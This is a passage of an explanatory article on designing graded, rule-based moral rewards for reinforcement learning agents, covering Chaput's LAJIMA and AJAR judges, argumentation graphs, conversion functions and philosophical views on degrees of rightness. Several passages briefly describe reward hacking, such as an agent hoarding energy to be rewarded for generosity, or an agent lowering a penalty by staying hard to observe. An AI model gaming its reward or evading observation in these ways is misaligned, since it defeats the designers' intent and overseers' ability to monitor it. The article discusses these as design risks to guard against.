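# Graded moral judgements for reward design: fuzzy logic and weighted argumentation

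## Moral rules, rewards and the threshold problem

Machine ethics studies how to make machines behave acceptably towards people and one another. Much of its recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action. Some designers calculate the reward from explicit moral rules or arguments, which other people can read and dispute. These rules give verdicts such as "moral" or "immoral", which change only when the behaviour crosses a threshold, so an agent can improve considerably without its reward changing. Graded moral judgements are meant to fix this by letting a rule or argument apply to a degree. The tools for this are fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true, and weighted argumentation, where arguments and the attacks on them have strengths.

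### Learning from a reward

At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Rémy Chaput contrasts this with supervised learning in *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis on teaching agents to respect moral values. In supervised learning, the program receives the correct output after each attempt and can measure its error. A reward indicates only how satisfactory the action was, so the agent has to find better actions by trying them.

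What the agent learns is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state so as to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. One well-known method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of a state s and an action a. The entry estimates the long-run reward of taking that action there. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates the entry:

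Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards relative to the present one. Suppose an entry is 0.4, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, the reward is 1 and the best entry in the new state is 0.2. The new entry is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.79.

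The table's accuracy depends on the agent's experience, so the agent has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best and comparing the results. If two actions earn the same reward and lead to the same state, their entries converge to the same value, and the agent has no basis for preferring either. Most of the problems with using moral rules as a source of rewards come from this.

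### Why anyone writes a reward as rules

Changing the reward is the usual way to put ethics into such a learner. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed papers published up to January 2024 and listed 22 that modified the reward function and 8 that modified the policy. Most rewards in reinforcement learning are mathematical functions, which suits the learning algorithm because it takes a number as its reward.

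In *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, Chaput argues for rules by considering who ought to write the reward. Someone who runs an energy network, or a moral philosopher, may know what behaviour to expect but be unable to express it as a formula, and a regulator who wants to check the result may be unable to read one. A rule such as "buying more than 100 watt-hours from the national grid works against environmental sustainability" is already in plain language. An expert can object to the 100 watt-hour threshold, and a designer can change it, or delete the rule, and leave the learning program to adapt. This is useful if one expects moral opinion to shift during the system's life.

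It is less certain how readable the rules are. Chaput ran no user study, and cites the case of Mycin, an early medical expert system. Mycin could display the trace of rules it had triggered, but doctors still found the system hard to understand and to extend with their own knowledge.

A deeper objection is reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward through behaviour that nobody intended. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) accepts that a designer can tie a reward directly to a rule-based judge, but warns of this risk and recommends exploring alternatives to hand-made rewards, in particular learning the reward from human feedback. But according to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026), the moral behaviour an agent learns this way does not carry over to new environments, and the agent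 can offer no justification beyond having maximised its reward. A rule-based judge at least leaves a record of which rule fired. For a designer who needs that record, the question is how good a reward the rules can provide.

### Judges for a simulated energy grid

In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (2021), Chaput, Duval and colleagues presented an early answer, which the thesis develops under the name LAJIMA (Logic-based Agents for JudgIng Morally-embedded Actions). They moved the reward function from the simulated environment to judging agents, which are programs that each hold the rules for one moral value and score other agents' actions by them.

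The test bed, which Chaput describes in *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, is a simulated neighbourhood on a small shared electricity grid. Every building has solar panels, a battery and a learning agent that manages its energy. At each step the agent sets six quantities: how much energy to consume from the local grid, store from that grid, consume from the battery, give back to the neighbours, buy from the national grid and sell to it. It receives eleven observations, among them its battery level, its comfort, the hour and a measure of how equally comfort is spread. The small version has 20 households, 5 offices and a school.

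Four judges watch over it. In plain words, their rules hold that:

- improving a building's comfort is moral (security of supply);
- making its occupants pay too much is immoral (affordability);
- making comfort more equal across buildings is moral (inclusiveness);
- avoiding trade with the national grid is moral (environmental sustainability).

In Chaput's *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, judging begins by turning numbers into statements that a logic program can handle. An observation of 0.27 for the battery becomes the belief storage(0.27). The agent's actions are fractions of the building's maximum, which is 2,500 watt-hours for a household, so a choice of 0.78 for grid consumption becomes consumegrid(1950). The judge then gives each part of the action a moral evaluation with respect to the judge's own moral value. It labels the part moral if, under its rules,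 the part supports the value, immoral if the part defeats it, and neutral otherwise. For instance, the sustainability judge labels the buying part moral when the quantity is at most 100 and immoral when it is more.

The last stage turns the labels into a numerical reward. Each judge divides its number of moral labels by its total number of moral and immoral labels, or returns 0.5 if every label is neutral. The reward is the average of the judges' results. In Chaput's worked example, two judges label the three parts of an action. The first labels them moral, neutral and neutral, and returns 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The second labels them immoral, immoral and moral, and returns 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The agent receives a reward of (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3.

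This is easy to follow but quite coarse. With six parts to label, one judge can return at most thirteen different numbers, however finely the agent adjusts its energy use. One moral label with five neutral ones produces a 1, the same as six moral labels. A household that cuts its purchases from 2,000 watt-hours to 200 still gets an immoral label for buying.

Agents learned from these rewards. Chaput trained them with two algorithms from *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023), which were built to keep adapting when the reward function changes. Chaput ran each scenario 10 times. Some scenarios had all four judges active, some had only one, and in others judges joined or left at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. The score was the average reward over all agents at the end of a run. It was near 1 with only the affordability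 judge or only the security-of-supply judge active, and about 0.5 with only the inclusiveness judge. Going from the small neighbourhood to one with 101 buildings made no statistically significant difference.

The score of 0.5 is hard to interpret because an agent gets it both when its action receives as many moral as immoral labels and when the judge assigns no label. The inclusiveness judge also used hard cut-offs. When comfort was unequal, one pair of its rules labelled buying energy moral for a building whose well-being was below 90 percent of the general level and immoral for one above 120 percent, and gave no label in between. Chaput did not vary these cut-offs, so it is unknown whether they lowered the score. Because the aim was a proof of concept, Chaput also did not retune the learning algorithms for the new rewards or compare them with standard ones. Chaput wrote that the results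 "could have been better", and that the rules may have been too naive and given the agents too little information.

### The ten percent limit

Chaput illustrates the difficulty with a single rule. Suppose a judge counts a household's behaviour as moral only if the household uses at most 10 percent more energy than the average. At one step it uses 20 percent more than the average and earns no reward. At the next, while exploring, it uses 12 percent more. This is better but still over the limit, so the household again earns no reward, and the agent gets no signal that it should continue in this direction. It may well try something else next, possibly something worse.

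The thesis prints a numerical formula for roughly the same idea, R = consumed − 1.1 × average. This has the wrong sign for a reward, because it grows as the household uses more energy, and an agent that maximised it would learn to waste energy. Reversing the sign gives R = 1.1 × average − consumed. The table compares the reversed formula with the rule for an average of 1,000 watt-hours, assuming that the rule gives a reward of 1 for a moral verdict and 0 for an immoral one.

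| Household's use (Wh) | Above average | Reward from the rule | Reward from the reversed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 30% | 0 | −200 |
| 1,200 | 20% | 0 | −100 |
| 1,120 | 12% | 0 | −20 |
| 1,100 | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 1,050 | 5% | 1 | 50 |

The move from 20 to 12 percent raises the reward by 80 under the formula but does not change it under the rule. Even a drop from 20 to 19.99999 percent would change the formula's reward. The rule has two flat regions, which are ranges of behaviour over which the reward does not change. One covers everything above 10 percent, and the other covers 10 percent and below.

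However, replacing the rule with the formula changes the moral standard as well as the shape of the reward. The formula keeps rewarding cuts below the limit and rewards a household most for using no electricity at all, though the rule requires neither.

Chaput says the rule lacks a "gradient". "Gradation" is a safer word for how finely the reward distinguishes better from worse behaviour, because in calculus a gradient is the slope of a function at a point. The update rule above uses the rewards the agent receives and never calculates the reward's slope. A reward function shaped like a staircase with a thousand small steps has a slope that is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. It still has plenty of gradation, and an agent can climb it if its exploratory moves are larger than a step.

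Chaput uses the word in two senses. The first is the number of values a reward can take, so a function limited to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 has a low gradient. The second is that even a small difference in behaviour should produce a matching difference in the reward. A reward could take a thousand values and still be useless to the household above if it varied only below the 10 percent limit. Gradation therefore matters in the range of behaviour that the agent is likely to visit while it learns. The reward must also change in the right direction. The formula with the printed sign distinguishes 12 from 20 percent but gives the higher reward to the wrong one.

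Chaput starts from the premise that an action is rarely entirely correct or incorrect, and concludes that the reward should reflect improvement. Knoks and Slavkovik draw a distinction from philosophy that supports graded rewards for only some judgements. Good and bad come in degrees and allow a neutral middle, whereas right and wrong do neither. On this view, LAJIMA's labels are an odd mixture, with a neutral middle but no degrees. Alcaraz (2026) makes a related point in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, that an agent either complies with a norm or does not, while ethics leaves more room for compromise. If the 10 percent were a legal ceiling, the designer might want a sudden drop in reward at that point. If it is a rough guide to considerate use of a shared grid, the drop is an accident of how the rule was written.

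The rule's flatness comes from its cut-off. A mathematical function that equals 1 up to 1.1 times the average and 0 beyond is exactly as flat, so Chaput slightly overstates the advantage of mathematics in holding that functions offer gradation "by principle" and that symbolic methods offer less of it. It may therefore be possible to keep readable rules and soften their edges. Chaput's thesis names fuzzy logic and weighted argumentation as techniques that might do this, but tests neither. Chaput's later work has stayed with argumentation. From January 2026 to December 2027, Chaput leads SyCoSMA's *ECIÉA* project, which combines argumentation with reinforcement learning to explain agents' behaviour and to involve people from outside AI in designing rewards.

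### Arguments, attacks and defence

Weighted argumentation adds strengths to a theory that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Dung's theory represents a debate as a graph in which the nodes are arguments and the arrows are attacks. An attack is a reason not to accept the argument it points at. The graph leaves out the inner structure of the arguments.

Chaput's example again concerns energy use, and has three arguments. The first is that the agent did not consume too much. The second is that the agent consumed more than the average of all agents, and it attacks the first. The third is that the agent had been short of energy for several steps. It attacks the second, and so defends the first.

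To decide which of these arguments to accept, a judge can start with those that nothing attacks. Only the third qualifies, so the judge accepts it. The judge then rejects whatever the third argument attacks, which is the second. This leaves the first argument with no attacker, so the judge accepts it too. The first and third arguments together are the grounded extension of this graph. If the household had not been short of energy, the third argument and its attack would not apply, and the judge would accept the second argument and reject the first using the same procedure.

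A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if each of its attackers is attacked by a member of the set, so an argument with no attackers is always acceptable. A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments acceptable with respect to it. A graph can have several complete extensions, and the smallest is called the grounded extension. Every graph has only one grounded extension, so a judge never has to choose between rival sets, and a program can find it in time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks.

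The drawback of the grounded extension is that it is cautious. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else breaks the tie, it contains neither. Alcaraz warns that this definition may produce undesired behaviour on graphs with mutual attacks or cycles, and advises using a different kind of extension for them.

Attack and defence let a judge make exceptions, such as the one for a household that has been short of energy, but they don't remove flat regions by themselves. "The agent consumed more than the average" is as true at 12 percent above the average as at 20, so the same arguments in this graph survive in both cases. AJAR, the thesis's second system, builds its rewards by counting the surviving arguments for and against an action, so it would give the household the same reward at both levels.

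## Building a reward by counting arguments for and against

AJAR (Argumentation-based Judging Agents for ethical Reinforcement learning) counts surviving arguments without giving them strengths. Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues (2023), in *AJAR*, released the code with a version of the energy-grid simulation. Chaput's *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* describes the method in more detail. To justify its extra parameters, a graded method has to improve on AJAR, which is already more graded than LAJIMA.

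### One graph for each moral value

AJAR keeps one judging agent per moral value but replaces the judge's rules with an argumentation graph. The graph is a tuple ⟨A, R, Fp, Fc⟩, where A is the set of arguments and R is the set of attacks between them. Fp contains the pros, arguments that the action was moral with respect to the judge's value, and Fc contains the cons, arguments that it was immoral. The remaining arguments are neutral. They never count towards the reward, but they can attack arguments that do.

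Every argument also has a condition that is either true or false in a given situation. *Argumentation-based reward functions*, a guide to the software, shows how a designer writes an argument by giving it a short name, an optional description, a condition such as "comfort is above 90 percent", and a label of pro or con. The designer then adds the attacks.

Each moral value has its own graph, so arguments about one value cannot attack arguments about another. An older approach, value-based argumentation, puts all the values into one graph and ranks them. Chaput considers that approach well suited to choosing an action, but prefers separate graphs for judging an action. With separate graphs, a designer can add or remove a value without working out how its arguments interact with those about every other value.

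AJAR's conditions can refer to the whole neighbourhood because its judges have the full state of the simulation, including what the other agents did. They can therefore compare a household with the average. LAJIMA's judges used only the judged agent's own observations and actions. AJAR's wider access raises a privacy concern, since some residents may not want to share that data.

The designer can use attacks to close loopholes. Chaput imagines an agent that hoards energy at one step so that it can give energy away at the next step and be rewarded for generosity. To prevent this, the designer can add an argument that is true when the agent stored a lot of energy at the previous step, and that attacks the argument "the agent gave energy". The gift then no longer counts in the agent's favour.

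### From a situation to a number

After each action, AJAR calculates the reward in five steps:

1. Each judge drops the arguments whose conditions are false, along with their attacks.
2. It computes the grounded extension of the remaining graph.
3. It counts the pros and cons in that extension.
4. A conversion function turns the two counts into a number.
5. An aggregation function merges the judges' numbers into one reward, by taking their average, their minimum, or a random draw that favours the lowest.

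For the second step, AJAR uses a fast algorithm from *Computing Grounded Extensions Of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Nofal, Atkinson and Dunne, 2021). In a later version of AJAR, Alcaraz also includes the agent's ordinary task reward in the last step, so the agent learns the task and the moral values together.

*Argumentation graphs*, an appendix to Chaput's thesis, works through an example for affordability. The graph, which *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.argumentation.affordability* gives in full, has three pros, seven cons and three neutral arguments. In the example, a building has reached a very good level of comfort by buying a lot of energy, but it has made money from its trades overall and has not consumed more than it needed.

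The judge first drops five arguments: three that the building over-consumed (by more than 10, 20 and 30 percent), one that its comfort was bad, and one that it bought hardly any energy.

Nothing now attacks "good comfort", "average comfort" or "positive payoff", so the judge accepts all three. "Good comfort" and "positive payoff" both attack the four cons about buying energy, so the judge rejects those cons. One of them had been attacking "bias", a pro whose condition is always true, so the judge can now accept "bias" too. The accepted arguments therefore include two of the three pros, "positive payoff" and "bias", and none of the cons. In effect, a building may buy a lot of energy under this graph if the purchase brings good comfort or the building does not lose money.

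### Five ways to convert the counts

Chaput gives five conversion functions. In the formulas below, p and c are the numbers of surviving pros and cons, and P and C are the numbers of pros and cons in the complete graph. M is the largest value of p + c so far in the simulation. The last three columns apply the functions to a graph with four pros and four cons, with M = 4.

| Function | Formula | 3 pros, 0 cons | 4 pros, 0 cons | 2 pros, 2 cons |
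|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | p / (p + c), or 0.5 if nothing survives | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| diff | p/P − c/C | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| ratio | (p² − c²) / M | 2.25 | 4 | 0 |
| grad | 0.5 + 0.5 · p/P − 0.5 · c/C | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5 |
| offset | (1 + p) / (1 + c), but at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only diff, ratio and grad reflect the improvement from three pros to four. Under simple, the reward is 1 if there are only pros and 0 if there are only cons, however many there are. All four graphs in the released simulation use simple by default.

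Offset fixes the problem at the bottom of the scale. Three cons and no pros give 1/4, and a fourth con lowers this to 1/5. At the top, offset is flatter than simple. It returns 1 whenever there are no cons, as Chaput points out, but also whenever there are at least as many pros as cons. An action with four pros and four cons therefore gets a reward of 1, as does an action about which no argument survives. An agent trained on offset can keep an immoral habit without losing reward if it also has a moral habit to balance it.

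Diff and grad are the same function on different scales, −1 to 1 for diff and 0 to 1 for grad, because grad = (1 + diff)/2. Any change that raises one also raises the other. Both are finer-grained than LAJIMA's labels. With the affordability graph's three pros and seven cons, grad has 31 possible values and simple has 18, although the attacks rule some of them out. A LAJIMA judge with six parts to label has 13 possible values.

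Chaput objects that diff assumes all the pros, or all the cons, can survive at the same time. The same objection also applies to grad. The inclusiveness graph in *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.argumentation.inclusiveness* has four cons. Three apply when a building's comfort is at least 5, 10 or 15 points above the average, and the fourth applies when it is at least 10 points below. No building can be both above and below the average, so at most three cons survive and grad never falls below 0.125. A building far below the average that gives no energy away triggers only the fourth con and still receives 0.375.

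In *Source code for ajar.judgment*, the grad function returns 0.5 in every situation if the graph has no pros or has no cons. A designer who writes down only prohibitions would therefore get a constant reward from grad, though not from diff.

Ratio is meant to avoid the unreachable maximum by dividing by M, a number of arguments that have actually survived together. As printed, though, it can exceed 1. Since p² − c² equals (p − c)(p + c), the reward is p − c whenever p + c equals M, so four pros and no cons give a reward of 4 when M is 4. The code uses the same formula and doesn't cap the result. This may be a mistake, because Chaput discusses the function as if it returned fractions such as 1/2 and 1/3. Dividing p − c by M would give 0.75 and 1 for the two cases in the table.

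That repair would leave two other problems. M can grow during a simulation, so the same behaviour can earn less later. Under the printed formula, three pros give a reward of 3 when M is 3, but 2.25 once M reaches 4. The code also keeps a single M for all the judges that use the function. If one judge has a large graph in which many arguments survive together, the large M it produces reduces the size of the rewards from judges with smaller graphs.

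### Approximating a slope with steps

A designer can add gradation in ordinary argumentation by writing several arguments with staggered thresholds. Chaput's example has three arguments, with thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 percent above the average consumption. If the agent consumes 27 percent more than the average, the first two are true and the third is false. If all three are cons and nothing attacks them, the number of surviving cons rises from zero to three as consumption grows. In general, n thresholds divide the range into n + 1 bands, and a function such as grad gives each band its own reward.

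The released graphs use this technique throughout, but they compare a building's consumption with its own need, not the average. The table below applies the security-of-supply graph from *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.argumentation.supply_security* to a household with 97 percent comfort when the shared grid has a moderate amount of energy. The graph has four pros and seven cons.

| Consumption above need | Surviving pros | Surviving cons | simple | grad | offset |
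|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More than 10%, up to 20% | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1 |
| More than 20%, up to 30% | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| More than 30% | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Three thresholds give four levels under simple and grad, but the steps are very uneven. Crossing the 10 percent line takes away half the reward under simple, while crossing each later line takes away a tenth or less. The first drop is larger because the 10 percent argument counts as a con and also attacks two pros about good comfort, one of which had been suppressing a con that is always true. The reward therefore still drops sharply at 10 percent, as it did with the single rule, but the extra arguments add smaller drops beyond it, which give a heavy consumer some reason to cut back.

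Even so, the household from the ten percent example would get no more reward for going from 20 percent to 12, if we read those figures as percentages above its need. Both fall in the second band, because the next argument applies only above 20 percent. With a threshold every two points from 10 to 30 percent, five of these cons would apply at 20 percent and only one at 12, so the reduction would raise the reward. That would take 11 arguments instead of the graph's current three. Halving the width of the flat regions roughly doubles the number of arguments.

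It can also double the number of attacks. In the affordability graph, "good comfort" and "positive payoff" each attack all four arguments about buying energy, because each excuses buying at any level. If the designer added a fifth threshold and forgot those attacks, a building with a good excuse would still lose reward at that level.

A less visible drawback is that adding thresholds changes how much each concern matters. The affordability graph has three cons about over-consumption and four about buying. Under grad, the three can together subtract 0.21 from the reward and the four can subtract 0.29. If the designer replaced the three with 11 to get a smoother slope, over-consumption could subtract 0.37 and buying only 0.13. Because every con in a graph carries the same weight, a change meant to make measurement finer would also make over-consumption the more serious fault.

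Whether staggered thresholds produce graded rewards also depends on the conversion function. The inclusiveness graph has thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 points above average comfort, but under simple, a building that gives no energy away earns 0 once it passes any of them. The three thresholds therefore produce only two levels, 0.5 and 0, whereas grad would give four (0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125). The other three graphs partly avoid this through always-true pros like "bias". As long as one pro survives, simple returns 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for one, two and three cons. But these arguments don't describe the agent's behaviour, and a reader of the graph has to know the conversion function to see what effect they have.

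### What the scores can and cannot compare

Chaput tested AJAR on the simulated grid with the same four moral values used for LAJIMA. The experiments varied the conversion function, the three aggregation functions, the size of the neighbourhood, and whether energy needs followed a full year or one averaged day. As with LAJIMA, in some scenarios all four judges were active throughout, and in others judges joined or left partway through.

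The agents learned with the same two algorithms as before, Q-SOM and Q-DSOM. Both use self-organising maps to group continuous observations and actions into a limited number of entries for a Q-table (Chaput, 2022, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*). Each scenario again had 10 runs.

Every combination scored above 0.9. Chaput concludes that all the conversion functions offer enough gradation for the agents to learn from. The result shows that agents can learn to earn high rewards from counted arguments, including when judges join or leave. Offset, grad and simple scored slightly higher than diff and ratio, which might suggest they are better functions.

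The scores cannot support that ranking, because each run's score is an average of the same reward that its agents trained on. Changing the reward function therefore changes both the training and the scale used to score it. An action with two of four possible pros and two of four possible cons scores 0 under diff and ratio, 0.5 under simple and grad, and 1 under offset. If agents behaved identically under diff and grad and every judge returned 0.92 under diff, the same behaviour would score 0.96 under grad. The small lead of grad over diff could come entirely from this arithmetic. Offset's high scores are even less informative, since it gives the full reward to any action with as many pros as cons. Ratio has no fixed maximum, so a score above 0.9 may be far below what the agents could have achieved.

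Comparing the functions would require scoring all the runs on a common measure, such as the energy bought from the national grid or how much comfort varies between buildings.

The comparison with LAJIMA has a similar weakness. Chaput writes that the experiments "tend to show a better gradient" for AJAR, whose scores were all above 0.9, while LAJIMA's agents reached only about 0.5 with the inclusiveness judge alone. But AJAR's judges used different criteria, had more information and converted their verdicts differently, so the scores do not isolate the effect of gradation. Chaput also did not run AJAR with the inclusiveness judge alone.

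The comparison between the two learning algorithms is sounder, because both can be trained and scored on the same reward. Q-DSOM did better than Q-SOM in most experiments, and the difference was statistically significant.

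## Deciding what a moral degree measures

LAJIMA and AJAR calculate rewards by counting, so a reward of 0.7 from either reflects how many labels or arguments favoured the action. Fuzzy logic and weighted argumentation attach numbers to the individual judgements, where 0.7 can mean several different things. The designer has to choose a meaning before building anything, because it determines what evidence could show the number to be wrong and which calculations with it make sense.

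### Five readings of 0.7

| What the number measures | Example of 0.7 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| How far a vague word applies | Using 24 percent more energy than the average is "excessive" to degree 0.7 | Using more or less energy |
| How strong a reason is | The high price of a purchase counts against it with strength 0.7 | The occupants becoming richer |
| How serious a wrong is | Leaving a neighbour without heating is 0.7 of the way from no wrong to the worst wrong on the scale | A colder night |
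| How confident the judge is | With a faulty meter, there is a 70 percent chance that a household broke the limit | A working meter |
| How many values are respected | An action respects seven of ten moral values | Respecting an eighth |

One case can score very differently on these readings. Suppose a household uses 24 percent more energy than the average on a sunny afternoon, when the grid has a surplus, and a perfect meter records it. Its consumption is excessive to degree 0.7 and the judge is certain of the facts, but the reason against the behaviour is weak and the household has hardly wronged anyone.

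Averaging two readings of a moral degree produces a number with no meaning of its own. For example, a penalty might average the degree to which a household's consumption is excessive with the probability that it left a neighbour short of energy. If a heavy consumer scores 0.9 and 0.1, and a modest one scores 0.1 and 0.9, both get a penalty of 0.5, which is neither a degree of excess nor a probability. If a new meter then proves that the heavy consumer did leave a neighbour short, its penalty rises to 0.95 even though its behaviour has not changed. An agent trained on this penalty could lower it by using less energy, but also by staying hard to observe.

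Some combinations do make sense, such as multiplying the probability of a wrong by its seriousness to get an expected seriousness. *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* (Hurka, 2019) discusses a medical example from the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows why both numbers matter. A doctor has three treatments. One of the first two will cure the patient completely and the other will kill, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The third is safe and cures the patient almost entirely. The doctor should clearly choose the third, even though it is certain to be wrong relative to the facts, since one of the others would have done better.

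A judge that scored the treatments by their probability of being wrong would give the safe one 1, the worst score, and each gamble 0.5. If killing the patient has a seriousness of 1 and an incomplete cure has a seriousness of 0.02, the expected seriousness is 0.5 for each gamble and 0.02 for the safe treatment, which correctly ranks the safe treatment best.

### Fuzzy degrees and probabilities

When reading a moral degree, people most often confuse the degree to which a word applies with the probability that something is true. Bezdek (1993), in *Fuzzy Models*, separates the two with a story about a traveller who finds two bottles after a week in the desert without a drink. According to its label, bottle A has a membership of 0.91 in the fuzzy set of drinkable liquids, a set to which things can belong by degrees. Bottle B has a probability of 0.91 of being drinkable.

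A membership of 0.91 means that the liquid in A is fairly similar to a perfectly drinkable one. It might be swamp water, but it won't be acid. A probability of 0.91 means that about nine in every hundred bottles like B hold something undrinkable, possibly deadly. Most people would choose A. The traveller opens the bottles and finds beer in A and hydrochloric acid in B. The beer's membership is still 0.91, but the probability that B is drinkable drops to 0.

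A membership degree is not always a safer choice than an equal probability. If both labels had shown 0.5, Bezdek expects that many people would switch to B, because a liquid with a membership that low is presumably unfit to drink, while B at least offers an even chance of being drinkable. Whether 0.5 means unfit depends on how the modeller drew the membership function, and a vague word does not determine a single function.

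Woodall and Davis (1994), in *Comments on "Editorial"*, replied that probability can be used much more like membership than the story suggests. For instance, 0.91 could be the share of people who would call the liquid drinkable, and opening the bottle need not change that share. The story therefore doesn't prove that designers need fuzzy logic, but it does give them a way to check which kind of number they have. They can imagine learning every relevant fact about the case. A probability that a household broke the 10 percent limit would then become 0 or 1, while consumption that was excessive to degree 0.7 would still be excessive to that degree.

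A person who is morally uncertain divides their confidence among ethical theories, and these degrees of confidence are probabilities. For example, a person might find two theories equally credible. Under a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their outcomes, killing one person to save five is right. Under a deontological theory, which forbids some acts even when they would do more good, it is wrong. The person therefore assigns a probability of 0.5 to the killing being wrong. This doesn't mean that the killing is half wrong, because neither theory has that result. No experiment can show which theory is correct, but if the person became certain of one, the probability would go to 0 or 1.

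Here too, confidence alone is not enough to decide which act to choose. Hurka reports an argument by Andrew Sepielli about someone torn between two moral views. Suppose that on one view, with a probability of 0.6, act B is a wrong of seriousness 1, and on the other, with a probability of 0.4, act A is a wrong of seriousness 10. The expected seriousness is 4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the person should do B, even though the more probable view condemns it. The calculation assumes that both views measure seriousness in the same units, and Hurka points out that this assumption raises its own difficulties.

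### Whether rightness comes in degrees

Graded rewards seem to make sense only if an act can be more or less right. Philosophers disagree about whether it can, and their positions lead to reward functions of different shapes.

*The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (Norcross, 2006) argues against the usual consequentialist view that an act is right if it produces enough good and wrong otherwise. Suppose Jones ought to give 10 percent of income to charity. On this view, moving from 9 to 10 percent turns a wrong act into a right one, whereas moving from 11 to 12 percent only improves an act that was already right. But each increase gives charity the same extra $5,000 and does as much good, so a utilitarian should care equally about both. Norcross adds that any choice of threshold is arbitrary.

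This is very close to Chaput's complaint about the household that cut its excess from 20 to 12 percent and earned nothing. However, Norcross removes right and wrong from basic morality rather than making rightness a matter of degree, and keeps only comparisons of how much better or worse one act is than another. A reward based on this view would rise with the good done, with no threshold at 10 percent. Norcross addresses only people who already accept consequentialism, and concedes that many of the properties deontologists care about, such as whether an act keeps a promise, are not naturally matters of degree.

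Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, counters that one can derive an absolute like "wrong" from a gradable property like goodness, and that a threshold need not be arbitrary. For example, a household electricity limit would not be arbitrary if engineers set it at the load where the local grid begins to fail. Mason, in *Degrees and Demands*, keeps the idea that morality makes demands but allows that they sometimes come in degrees.

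In *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, Peterson argues that rightness itself comes in degrees. If the choice is between giving Alice 100 units of well-being and Bob 50, or giving each of them 60, the first option is right with respect to total well-being and the second is right with respect to equality. Peterson concludes that both are "a little bit right and a little bit wrong". This resembles counting how many values an act respects, but it doesn't support taking a weighted average of them. Peterson holds that there is no exact exchange rate between well-being and equality, and that a theory which merges them into one composite score has only one moral dimension.

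Peterson's main argument is that an all-or-nothing verdict hides the losing consideration. The loser's goal in a 3–1 football defeat makes no difference to who won, but Peterson thinks a final moral verdict has to reflect every consideration. Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, reply that a complete moral analysis can show the losing consideration by listing a verdict for each one, and still end in a plain "right" or "wrong". Crisp (2016), in *Rightness, parsimony, and consequentialism*, also defends the all-or-nothing view.

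Their reply works for a person who can read the analysis, but a learning agent receives only the final number, so anything the designer leaves out of that number cannot guide its learning.

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) describes a widely held view that assigns degrees to reasons. Reasons for and against an act have weights, and the heavier side determines whether the act is required or forbidden. If the sides balance, the act is optional. Suppose you have promised not to touch a cake, and a starving child needs it. The promise is a reason against giving the cake away, but the child's hunger outweighs it, so you must give it. A reward could use the verdict, which stays the same until the balance tips, or the balance itself, which varies with every reason.

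Hurka also treats wrongness as all or nothing but lets wrongs differ in seriousness. He compares this with height: a person is either over six feet tall or not, but someone who is six feet ten is over by much more than someone who is six feet one. Hurka argues that a theory without such degrees has trouble distinguishing a lying promise to have lunch from murder.

There are at least two ways to measure how serious a violation is. One uses only the strength of the violated duty. The other subtracts the strength of any duty the act fulfils. If act A violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while act B violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1, then A is worse by the first measure (10 against 6) and B is worse by the second (5 against 4).

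Using the measure by strength as a reward can bring back the flat region. Someone who should save ten people from drowning but saves only six, to avoid missing a television show, would score no better than someone who saved nobody. Hurka prefers the gap for cases like this, where the duty is to do good. For killing and similar acts, he leans towards a mixture of the two. In one example, killing one person is permissible only to save at least twenty. Killing one to save five would then be as serious as failing to save twenty by strength, fifteen by gap, and seventeen and a half by an equal mixture.

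Hurka's view also suggests a useful shape for the reward. On this view, right acts within a single choice do not differ in importance, but wrong acts differ in seriousness. Under the 10 percent rule, the reward would therefore be flat up to the limit and fall gradually beyond it. The household would earn something for going from 20 percent to 12, but nothing more for going below 10.

### Whether reasons add up

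A designer who gives reasons weights will probably want to add them. Keeling argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that addition cannot represent two ordinary kinds of case. In the first kind, two factors are both needed. For example, you should believe that a woman in a pub is the secret agent you came to meet only if she has both a grey trenchcoat and a certain badge. In the second kind, either factor is enough. For example, if you still have baked beans and a purple scarf on your shopping list, you should enter a shop that sells either one.

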